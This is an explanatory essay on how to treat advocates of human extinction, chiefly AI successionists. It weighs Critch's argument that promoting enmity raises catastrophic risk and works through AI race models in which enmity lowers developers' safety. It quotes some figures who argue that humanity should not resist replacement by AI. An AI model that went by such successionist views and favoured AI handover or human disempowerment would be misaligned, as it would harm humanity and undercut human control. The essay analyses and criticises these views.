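# Whether respectful engagement with advocates of human extinction helps or harms the prospects of avoiding catastrophe

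## Who advocates human extinction, and what would engaging with them mean?

A small number of people think human extinction would be acceptable or even good. Some are philosophers and activists who think that life contains too much suffering, or that humans do too much damage to other living things. Others work on, write about or invest in artificial intelligence, and expect machines to replace humanity. People who want to prevent human extinction disagree about how to treat these advocates, especially the second group. Some argue that hostility causes conflict and pushes AI developers to race each other. Others respond that people should not tolerate such a view without a far stronger case than anyone has yet made for it, and that courtesy gives it legitimacy.

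Both camps fear catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, including through war or a race in which AI developers give up safety to be first. A pro-extinction view is the belief that human extinction would be good, or better than humanity's survival. This definition excludes people who merely accept some risk of extinction, which matters because people often lump together five positions that have little in common when they argue about this in public.

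### Five positions

One position, antinatalism, holds that having children is wrong because every child will face pain, grief and death. If everyone chose to act on it, humanity would die out. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies threats to human survival, notes in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* (2025) that most antinatalists, including the philosopher David Benatar, reject violence and rely on persuasion. Efilism (from "life" spelled backward) adds the claim that sparing people future suffering can justify suicide and, on one reading, murder. Efilists want all life to end, and Torres estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred of them. One of them, Guy Edward Bartkus, set off a homemade bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025, killing himself and injuring four other people.

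Other people want humanity to go extinct for the sake of the biosphere. The usual example is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members believe that humans cannot help destroying the natural world and ought to die out. *Unpicking Extinction*, an online essay that sorts the various views, classes this reasoning as "misanthropic" antinatalism because it is based on the harm humans cause rather than the harm they suffer.

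Efilists and the voluntary extinction movement both want humans to die out without successors, which Torres calls final extinction. Torres uses "terminal extinction" for the end of the biological species, whether or not anything succeeds it. People who want AI to take over would regard final extinction as a calamity, because it would leave nobody, human or artificial, to carry on. They therefore have a reason, which efilists lack, to fear nuclear war.

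Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, or that we should not resist if it does. Some advocates explicitly call for human extinction. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that artificial creatures could lead better lives on the same finite resources and that we should then "engineer our extinction". Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, calls for a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, run the government and decide the future of life. His definition requires humans to give up control but leaves open whether any would survive.

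Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, counts as a successionist based on other people's reports of his views. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Page also dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, and successionists accuse people who put humans first of doing this.

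Guillaume Verdon is harder to classify. In 2022, the physicist founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants developers to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes him as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Taken literally, this means that e/acc is indifferent to whether minds are biological or run on silicon. It doesn't express a wish for anyone to die, though Vox interprets the movement as willing to press ahead at humanity's expense.

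Some writers care less about whether replacement by AI would be good than about whether anyone should resist it. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children", who would go off to seek their own fortunes while their ageing parents faded out. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolution has made creatures wary of rivals living alongside them but indulgent toward descendants, and that future AIs count as descendants because they inherit our culture. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He later told the Wall Street Journal that he thought displacing humans would be OK if they really were holding the universe back from being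 the best it could be.

The claims that replacement is good and that it is unstoppable tend to appear together. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit predicts ideologies that present replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. But a person can expect an outcome without welcoming it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a big AI lab did not prefer rule by a superintelligence but saw no way around it. His greatest fear was that everyone might die, and he sounded resigned to losing control.

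The last position holds that extinction would be terrible but that some risk of it is worth running. It is included only because people keep confusing it with the others. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, has written that the death of every human would be a devastating tragedy, and he rejects the suggestion that he finds extinction acceptable. But he thinks a civilisation of AIs could carry on and be valuable, so he treats extinction as a very great loss but not an infinite one. He concludes that faster AI development could be right even if it slightly raises the risk of extinction, because of the lives that better medicine would save.

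Many people who build AI are closer to Barnett than to Faggella. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found leading researchers giving odds of 10% or 20%, and sometimes far more. Someone who gives such odds and keeps building AI is taking an enormous gamble with other people's lives, which is a serious charge but a different one from wanting humans gone.

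### Who rejects the label

Torres uses "pro-extinctionist" for a much larger set of people, many of whom, Torres concedes, would vehemently reject the label. *Digital Eugenics* includes the investor Peter Thiel, although Thiel, after a long hesitation, answered yes when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky has said that he would sacrifice humanity for superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy existence, if that were a reliable way to get them and the only one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called merging with machines our best chance of surviving alongside them. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres describes the same merger as the disappearance of the species.

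Behind the wide label is a forecast. Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, on which ordinary humans live on beside posthumans, from a replacement view, on which they do not. In Torres (2026), *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the argument is that coexistence would collapse into replacement, because humans would be useless to their superiors and would go on using up resources. This may well be correct. But it is a claim about what would happen, which Altman could dispute in good faith, and so it cannot establish that he holds a pro-extinction view. What a person wants is the better guide to how one should talk to him. (Whether to stop him is another matter, and there the forecast may count for more.)

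Torres has the stronger case on vocabulary. A transhumanist who says he opposes "human extinction" may mean only final extinction, and may count posthuman descendants as human. Listeners who take this as a promise to preserve *Homo sapiens* have misunderstood him, and he may not correct them.

A single sentence is poor evidence that someone advocates human extinction. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success "for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines. That reading is reasonable, but Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterward.

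A newer term, "handoverism", covers plans to let AIs take charge of the world. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks most AI companies know this is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He cites the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak as disavowing it. A permanent handover would be a catastrophe in the sense given above even if everybody survived, so some people would accept a catastrophe without favoring human extinction.

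### How common the view is

Nobody knows precisely how many people advocate human extinction. The estimate with the most direct basis comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably does not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

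If "hundreds" meant 300, Critch's range would run from three people to thirty. He did not draw a sample, and he published no list of questions. His colleagues are also not a cross-section of the industry, because a man who has worked on AI risk since 2012 will meet some people who want to argue with him and miss others who avoid the subject. His category is broad too. He says the attitudes that can lead a person to accept extinction include plain egoism and shortsightedness, as well as misanthropy and the habit of thinking of AIs as humanity's children. An egoist who would let humanity die out for the sake of his own projects cares too little about its survival, but he does not think extinction good.

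No known survey has asked AI researchers whether they would approve of humanity's replacement. The well-known polls measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that when AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", half of them answered 5% or more. These estimates don't show whether the researchers would dread or welcome that outcome.

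Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Vox that he meets many people in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out humans. But he told the Wall Street Journal that their number is small, though they hold very influential positions. These remarks could both be true of the people he knows.

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" for about 100 guests in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to a Wired article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella claimed that the guests included researchers from all the top Western labs and founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion. A Vox reporter attended the second event, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's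 AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that he was "okay with it" if no humans survived, since AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Attending these events did not mean agreeing with the idea. One speaker in New York, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. At the drinks, the reporter met transhumanists who hoped to preserve some version of humanity, as well as people who did not. The two events show that the idea has an audience inside the leading labs, but not what share of the labs' staff agree with it, so they are not enough to support Torres's conclusion that the view is now "closer to the mainstream".

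Secrecy makes advocates even harder to count. Vox's reporter could attend only if she agreed to name nobody except the keynote speakers. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes Faggella telling Wired that the big labs know AI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". He has an interest in believing in silent supporters. But stigma, meaning social disapproval that penalizes people for holding or acting on a view, would produce this silence, and any survey would have to find a way around it.

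### What engagement could mean

Respectful engagement is arguing or bargaining with people without insulting them or presuming bad faith. It implies neither agreement nor permission to act. Its opposite here is enmity, which means treating another party as someone to defeat rather than bargain with. In the formal model of an AI race, enmity is a number that measures how much worse a rival's safe win is than one's own. "Engaging" can mean anything from good manners to a signed deal, and a person might reasonably favour some forms and refuse others.

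The least demanding form of engagement is to refrain from insult. David Shapiro, who used to believe in replacement, observes that the socially acceptable response is to call its advocates delusional or mentally ill. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) instead sets out their arguments at full strength and says he disagrees, which gives them a fair hearing but nothing else they can use.

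Private conversation takes time and, usually, discretion. Critch could make his estimate only because colleagues told him what they thought, which they might not have done if they had expected him to denounce them. Because private conversation has no audience, it can do little to spread the view, but it also puts no public pressure on anyone.

Public debate also involves an audience, as Carson's appearance in New York did. Yudkowsky provided another example when he temporarily unblocked Verdon on X. *Unpicking Extinction* records that he drafted the sort of answer he would consider substantive, which combined a prediction that almost any AI would care about other minds with a promise to change course if the prediction proved false. Such a debate can show that a position lacks substance, but it can also introduce the position to people who had never heard of it.

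Giving someone a platform goes further, because the speaker addresses an audience without sharing the time with an opponent. Faggella's keynote was a platform in this sense, and news coverage is a partial one. Vox wrote about the successionists to call for a new humanism against them, but the article still carried their ideas to readers who would not have been invited to hear them in person.

Employment in AI development is a larger step still, since it gives a person influence over the systems themselves. Critch points out that this matters even if engineers learn to make AI reliably obedient, because an obedient AI does what its makers and users want, and some of them may not care whether humanity survives. An employer who took this seriously would face an awkward choice between asking applicants what they believe and only watching what they do.

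Negotiation is the most demanding form of engagement. Each side has to treat the other as a party whose consent is worth having, offer something, and trust the other to keep its word. A developer might agree to inspections or a slower schedule in return for assurances about what happens later, but someone who only believes that AI should replace humanity has no development work to inspect or slow down.

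The right answer can therefore differ between a person who only holds the view and one who is building AI. With an author or lecturer, the main concern is whether the idea spreads, so the important choice is whether to debate them, give them a platform or stay silent. Sutton is close to this case. He is revered but, as Landymore notes, he does not design the big companies' models or make the decisions there. With the lab researcher on the hotel balcony, his conduct at work matters more, as does how he and his employer behave toward rivals they distrust. Power is not the only factor, though, since Bartkus had none and built a bomb.

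Some people are in both situations at once. Verdon argues for acceleration online and also runs a company that aims to build the world's most efficient computers. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has invested in the company. A person could consistently think it wise to debate Verdon in public but unwise to fund him.

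## Why might hostility toward them make catastrophe more likely?

The main argument against hostility toward successionists is strategic and doesn't depend on whether they deserve courtesy. The worry is that publicly calling two groups enemies leads each to expect the worst of the other, stop looking for a deal and prepare to fight. If those groups build or regulate powerful AI, the fight could endanger everyone.

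### From enmity to catastrophe

In March 2026 the Berkeley safety researcher Critch set out the argument in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. He accuses some campaigners of "promoting enmity", by which he means drawing attention to hostility between groups in ways that make it more likely. He calls this a kind of hyperstition, a claim that helps to make itself true.

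Suppose two groups already have a tense and dangerous relationship, and a third party announces that their leaders want to destroy each other. If the leaders believe it, each will think it more likely that the other is acting in bad faith, which Critch defines as not being open to peaceful coexistence or to any arrangement that benefits both sides. In his extreme case, Alice becomes convinced that Bob wants the exact opposite of everything she wants. Any gain for Bob is then a loss for her, so she has little reason to look for an offer they would both accept, and preparing to beat him seems a better use of her time.

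Critch distinguishes this from conflict, which can be constructive. Two parties in conflict may both be working hard to find a solution that suits them, whereas enemies generally don't try to trade.

Critch says little about how conflict would lead to catastrophe, only that groups of humans or machines that expect to have to destroy each other are more likely to do it. His earlier writing describes the dangers in more detail. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he gave humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving the next 50 years without a major international effort to control how people use AI. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he saw a 50% chance that humanity survives the arrival of human-level AI but then gradually cedes control to it and dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. These numbers are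 his guesses, but in his view enmity could do damage in two ways. It could lead to war, and it could prevent rivals from agreeing on the rules that he thinks survival depends on.

Critch illustrates degrees of promoting enmity with a speaker called Alice, who thinks that the leaders of groups X and Y hate each other.

| Level | What Alice does |
|---|---|
| Not promoting enmity | When a member of another group asks her privately, she says that she isn't sure or that X and Y should answer for themselves |
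| Minimal | She tells one colleague, who has no connection to X or Y, that the leaders basically hate each other |
| Weak | She tells a few colleagues who do have connections to X and Y |
| Moderate | At a meeting that includes X and Y, she says that they obviously want to destroy each other if they can |
| Strong | In a high-profile social media post, she tells X's leader that Y's leader hates him and wants to destroy him |

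As Alice moves down the table, her audience grows and gets closer to the people concerned, and her claim becomes more extreme, from hatred to a wish to destroy. A speaker can therefore be less hostile by choosing a smaller audience or by claiming less. Critch ranks what Alice chooses to say rather than its effect, so he would still call the public post strong if everyone who read it already believed in the hatred.

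Critch guesses that perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity around AI to some degree. He bases this mostly on private conversations with activists, which he thinks it would be impolite to publicize. His one public example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubts that they would. He also found it strange that none of the top-ranked replies asked whether promoting enmity between military leaders and AI developers was helpful.

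His example is therefore about company leaders and the US government, not advocates of human extinction. Critch believes that promoting enmity is increasing the risk of extinction, but says he is only describing one harmful pathway, not trying to prove that belief. He accepts that open discussion has benefits that may outweigh the harm, and that it is hard to judge how much enmity any particular statement creates.

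### How a small loss of trust can start a race

A change in expectations alone could alter what developers do. In a simple example, two developers each choose whether to slow down for safety or race. The invented numbers below represent how good each developer judges each outcome to be for itself, after accounting for the risk of disaster.

| The developer's choice | If the other slows | If the other races |
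|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both developers like it best when both slow down, but neither wants to slow down alone, because it would then fall behind without making the world much safer.

If the other developer slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is better when 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3.

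If a developer puts the chance that its rival will slow down at 0.75, slowing down is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75, so it slows down. If it then hears something that lowers its estimate to 0.6, slowing down is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so it races, even though its rival has done nothing and its own preferences haven't changed.

The new estimate can also be self-fulfilling, like the hyperstition Critch describes. Once the first developer races, its rival has good reason to expect racing and should race too. Each gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had, and each can cite the other's behavior as proof that its suspicion was justified.

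In this example, distrust changes the outcome only if it lowers the figure from above 2/3 to below it. A fall from 0.95 to 0.8 or from 0.5 to 0.3 would make no difference. Hostile talk therefore matters most when developers are close to the threshold. If they already expect each other to race, one more insult does little harm, although it may make trust harder to rebuild later.

The size of the prize matters too. If racing against a cautious rival were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of p, and no amount of trust would help. Someone who thinks the first company to build superintelligence wins nearly everything sees the situation this way. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a law with penalties, would give that person a reason to hold back. The enmity parameter in the formal race model also acts by changing the payoffs.

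Nobody has measured how far a campaigner's post moves these estimates. Company leaders should learn far more from broken promises, poached staff and each other's past conduct than from a stranger on social media. One commenter under Critch's post similarly doubted that Yudkowsky's message was anyone's main reason to think that destroying a rival is a way to get things done. The argument that hostility makes catastrophe more likely is more convincing when the hostility is steady and comes from people the developers know and take seriously.

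### Applying the argument to successionists

The closest thing to a direct application is a discussion among readers of Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. One reader turned Kulveit's arguments against replacement into slogans, then felt bad about it. He now saw the slogans as something to be used against the other side, and he recalled a point, which he attributed to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that this sort of thing escalates a war of ideas between AI safety advocates and accelerationists.

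Another reader asked what was wrong with that. He wanted humanity to survive, which he thought meant winning a fight, and that required good ammunition. He thought that even "stop trying to murder our children, you sick freaks" might have a place in public debate. A prominent post in those words would belong at the top of Critch's scale. A third reader warned that catchy slogans can polarize people. Nobody in the exchange explained how polarization would lead to catastrophe, so the rest of the argument is an inference from Critch's reasoning, not a claim he has made.

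One reason is that hostility may make successionists less willing to cooperate with people who worry about AI risk. A lab researcher who keeps hearing that he is a would-be murderer may decide that these people will never deal with him fairly. He may then stop telling them what he thinks, ignore their warnings or oppose any inspection they propose.

Critch believes he has seen something like this happen. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he recalls that between about 2015 and 2020 many AI safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Facebook. Critch had once found LeCun's views thoughtful. By 2023 he thought LeCun's public statements on AI risk had become much worse, and he partly blamed LeCun's opponents. This is weak evidence, because LeCun might have said the same things even if everyone had been polite to him. He had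 his own scientific reasons for doubting the danger, and he worked for a company with a stake in the question.

In the same essay, Critch also argues that critics picked on OpenAI because it published more about its products and plans than other labs did, which gave them more to attack. Other companies would learn from this to say less. Successionists could learn the same lesson, which would make them even harder to count.

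Rivals can also make this inference, which may be more dangerous. Suppose the leaders of one lab hear that the people running another lab want humanity gone. Someone who doesn't mind human extinction has less reason to slow down for safety, so the first lab's leaders will sensibly think the other lab is less likely to slow down. In the example above, this could be enough to make them start a race, and they would believe they were protecting humanity.

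The first lab needs to know if the accusation is true, but nobody has a reliable count of successionists at any lab, and people often apply the label to those who don't fit it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that he would bring AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future even if their values differed from his. He compares this to giving some control to human children, and says he respects the autonomy and legal rights of people whose values he strongly opposes. People who want to protect human control could bargain with him over how much control AIs should get and when, but they won't try if they have mistaken him for an enemy of the human race.

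The argument against hostility is weakest when the person's goals really are incompatible with human survival. An efilist who wants all life to end resembles Critch's imaginary Bob, at least on the question of survival. It's hard to see what compromise such an efilist could accept that would also satisfy someone who wants humanity to live, and politeness won't change that.

### When the other side is already hostile

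Several people who replied to Critch thought he had neglected cases in which one side already treats the other as an enemy. If A is fighting B while B still treats A as a partner, B may be worse off than if it fought back. One commenter pointed out that people who promote enmity usually believe that A is already fighting B, that they are on B's side, and that B is too trusting.

The two-developer example partly supports them. A developer that slows down while its rival races gets 0 instead of 2, so it loses 2 by trusting wrongly. Wrongly distrusting a cautious rival loses it only 1, because it gets 3 by racing instead of 4 by slowing down. An even chance that the rival will be cautious is therefore not enough to make caution worthwhile, and talking a developer out of a well-founded suspicion leaves it worse off.

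But when distrust is misplaced, the cautious rival also loses 4. The two developers' combined total falls from 8 to 3, less than the 4 they would have if both raced. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore suspect others more readily than everyone else would want.

Another commenter thought that B should retaliate because A will have a reason to negotiate once it also suffers from the fight. Deterrence sometimes works like this, but only if A knows that it started the fight. If each side believes the other started it, each act of retaliation looks like a new attack. The same commenter said that one-sided enmity is especially bad when reasonable people disagree about which side a person is on. Successionism has this problem because outsiders often misjudge who holds the view.

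There are also ways to avoid exploitation without hostility. Suppose inspectors can detect racing early enough that a cautious developer ends up with 1 instead of 0 when its rival races. Slowing down is then worth 3p + 1, which beats racing whenever p is greater than 1/2. A developer that puts the chance at 0.6 would now slow down, since its expected payoff is 2.8 from slowing down and 2.6 from racing. It needs less trust because it has less to lose if it is wrong. One of Critch's commenters noted that even bitter enemies can accept limits of this kind, citing bans on chemical weapons.

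A commenter who defended *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* agreed that people benefit from warnings about their enemies. He didn't think Yudkowsky was giving Hegseth such a warning, because Yudkowsky was criticizing both Hegseth and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in the same period. The commenter thought this made each camp more hostile to the other. Someone else read Yudkowsky's message as a warning to political leaders in general that AI companies see them as an obstacle, which shows how hard it can be to tell a warning from a provocation.

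It is reasonable to fear exploitation by successionists. When Richard Sutton says that we should not resist succession, he is asking his opponents to give up their defenses. But they can refuse and still be polite to him.

### Anger as a way to stop harm

Another objection is that anger motivates people to act. One commenter imagined a group A whose actions will harm group B, though A sincerely believes they will help. In this scenario, B would act more readily out of anger than out of calm disagreement, so B could end up better off even if the two groups became enemies. Many successionists resemble group A. The commenter added that nobody has to lie to make B angry, because A's negligence is reason enough.

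Anger may also make a warning more believable. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, a post about the AGI industry, argues that campaigners who talk about reckless risks to everyone's children, but refuse to call the people responsible evil, look like hypocrites who don't believe their own warnings. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks.) One of Kulveit's readers expected that if humanity survives, it will probably be because someone turned public anger at an out-group against the development of superintelligence.

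This objection has some force. Governments seldom restrict a rich industry unless voters demand it, and angry people demand more. Friendly conversation also has limits. One commenter argued that persuading a researcher to quit delays AI only to the extent that his replacement is less able, because plenty of people will do the work for a fortune. If so, good relations with individual researchers matter less than a law that applies to all of them.

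Anger makes it harder to help opponents see their mistake. The angry group may also waste effort on attacks that hurt its opponents without making itself any safer. Those opponents may fight back and win. People who oppose AI companies should take that possibility seriously, because the companies have a lot of money and easy access to politicians.

Anger can also produce the wrong policy. One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's message to Hegseth, if it had any effect, would encourage governments to invoke sovereignty to limit the safety measures that developers impose. An official who sees AI companies as enemies may want to take control of their technology rather than stop it.

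Another critic noted that people who fear vaccines or genetically modified crops also sincerely believe that scientists are endangering their families, and said he didn't want them to hate those scientists. His opponent called the comparison dishonest, because accomplished scientists say that AI could kill everyone but don't say that about vaccines. His reply is a good answer about how dangerous AI is, but it doesn't address whether hatred would help prevent the danger.

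The case for mobilization is strongest when the anger is about building superintelligence, because voters can demand a ban on building it without believing that the builders want everyone dead. Neither Critch nor his critics offer data on whether condemning successionists makes their view less influential.

### Whether tact distorts the truth

If a speaker has to consider how much enmity each sentence will cause, he will sometimes say less than he believes. One commenter considered this a serious drawback and cited the relationship between Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. In his view, anyone who has followed the two men closely can see that their hostility goes beyond normal business competition. Yet policymakers attend AI summits, and researchers write plans for governing AI, on the assumption that the heads of these companies can work together. If that assumption is false, people need to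 say so, because the plans will fail.

The commenter also argued that, whatever the plan, many people care a great deal about honest inquiry and lose trust in a speaker they suspect of shaping the facts to achieve some effect. On that view, campaigners who play down what successionists believe could lose the public's trust even if they calmed the developers.

Critch answers part of the objection by saying that a speaker can avoid lying and still choose how much, how often and where to talk about enmity. But at the bottom of his scale, Alice says "I'm not sure" when asked whether two leaders hate each other. If she is fairly sure, her answer is untrue. Critch's other reply for her, that she would rather leave the question to the leaders, is honest but tells the listener nothing. A policymaker about to rely on the two leaders' cooperation should get a better answer than either.

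She could tell him what the leaders have done and said, and how confident she is about what it means. This would give him what he needs for his plan, and she wouldn't have to announce that the two men want to destroy each other, which she probably doesn't know.

Describing successionists precisely will often reduce hostility. Quoting Sutton's own words, for example, is more accurate and less inflammatory than saying he wants to kill your children. But some precise statements are alarming, such as Derek Shiller's call to "engineer our extinction". Nobody should tone these down to keep the peace, because that would be untruthful too.

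### Condemning the act without giving up on the person

The sharpest exchange in the comments on *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* began when a commenter compared AI developers to a mad scientist who performs life-threatening experiments on people without their consent. The commenter thought that other people have to restrain such a man rather than look for a mutually beneficial arrangement with him, and that developers who won't stop voluntarily "absolutely are enemies".

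The reply was that this confuses the belief that a person is doing something terrible and must stop with the belief that he would keep doing it even if he got everything he says he wants, because he values the harm itself. The first can be true of someone who has made a mistake, or who wants money or a cure for a disease. Talking to him is pointless only if the second is true.

The person who replied feared two consequences of confusing them. A developer who comes to think of himself as evil may feel free to do other evil things, and someone who could have talked him into stopping may decide he can't be persuaded and not try. The first is speculative, and the mad-scientist commenter said he would accept it if the developer quit. The second is harder to dismiss because it's the same mechanism Critch described, in which people who are sure an offer will fail don't make one.

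*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* takes the opposite view, arguing that people judge other people and not just their actions, so criticism of the act alone will sound evasive. Most people may think this way, but it is possible to hold someone responsible for what he does and still believe that he could stop, as parents and judges often do.

The distinction is harder to apply to successionists than to most developers. A researcher who builds dangerous AI for the salary can change jobs and keep his values. If he builds it because he thinks AI should replace us, criticism of his work is also criticism of something he cares about deeply, and he may take even careful criticism personally. A critic can still tell him that he has no right to decide this for everyone else, without calling him a monster.

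Yudkowsky, whom Critch criticizes for promoting enmity, has helped to show how to disagree with successionists without hostility. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, has a page titled *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* It answers people who ask why humans are worth protecting and why AIs shouldn't get what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they do care about other beings. They object that the AIs they expect to be built would not fulfill those broader values, and they call this a great tragedy. A successionist could respond by explaining why he expects something better, which he could hardly do if they had called him a freak.

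Critch's record shows that someone can dislike enmity without being lenient. In a 2023 essay, he asked people to be nice to those they disagree with, but also said that the US government should probably ban Microsoft from training large AI models because the company had released them recklessly. A commenter on his 2026 post went further and supported prison for people who get rich by building AGI with current methods. The same commenter objected to vague threats of violence against them and pointed out that countries at war still send diplomats and sign treaties.

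## When does enmity lead AI developers to cut safety?

In the two-developer example, suspicion starts a race by changing what each developer expects its rival to do. Enmity can also start a race, by making a developer mind losing more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of this effect that later researchers usually start from.

### How the race works

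Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set aside the case where e is above 1, in which teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

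Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a number μ. A weak team gains little by skipping precautions if μ is large, because the more capable team usually wins, but if μ is small, a team that skips them can beat a more capable one.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In every version that Armstrong and colleagues solved, less enmity meant less risk. More teams usually meant more risk, and they were surprised to find that more information about how capable the teams were did too.

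### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what money and staff they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

The n teams are identical, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average, while letting an equally careful rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The team therefore gains εes/μ by cutting safety.

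It also loses something. With probability 1/n it was going to win anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose s = 1. A team does better by cutting precautions when safety is above μ/(ne), and by adding them when it is below, because a win is then so likely to end in disaster that it is worth little.

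With two teams and μ = 1, the paper's formula becomes s = 1/(2e), where s is the level of safety the teams choose and e is the enmity between them. At e = 1 they choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. At e = 0.8 they choose 0.625, and the risk is 37.5%. At e = 0.5 they take every precaution, and the risk is zero. The table extends the calculation to races with more teams.

| Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams | Risk with five teams |
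|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 58% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The race is safe once enmity falls to μ/n, which is 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five. The teams therefore don't have to like each other, but a crowded industry needs much better relations than two rivals do. A small reduction in enmity helps least when enmity is very high. With two teams, lowering it from 1 to 0.8 cuts the risk by 12.5 percentage points, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the risk by another 37.5.

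### When teams know how capable they are

The encouraging zero depends on ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks for two teams with μ = 1:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
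| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak risks little by cutting safety, because it will seldom win and face the consequences. If its rival is just as weak, cutting safety can win it the race. A stronger team can't simply slow down, because a weaker and less careful team might then win. The risk in the middle column therefore stays above 33% at any level of enmity above zero.

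When all developers know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is ahead by a gap of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity, or 1 if the gap is larger than e. With a gap of 0.25, it would choose a safety level of 0.25 at an enmity of 1 and 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5.

AI companies today know at least roughly what their own systems can do, and they publish test results, so their situation is closer to the two right-hand columns than to the left one. There, halving the enmity still reduces the risk, but the race remains too dangerous to be worth running.

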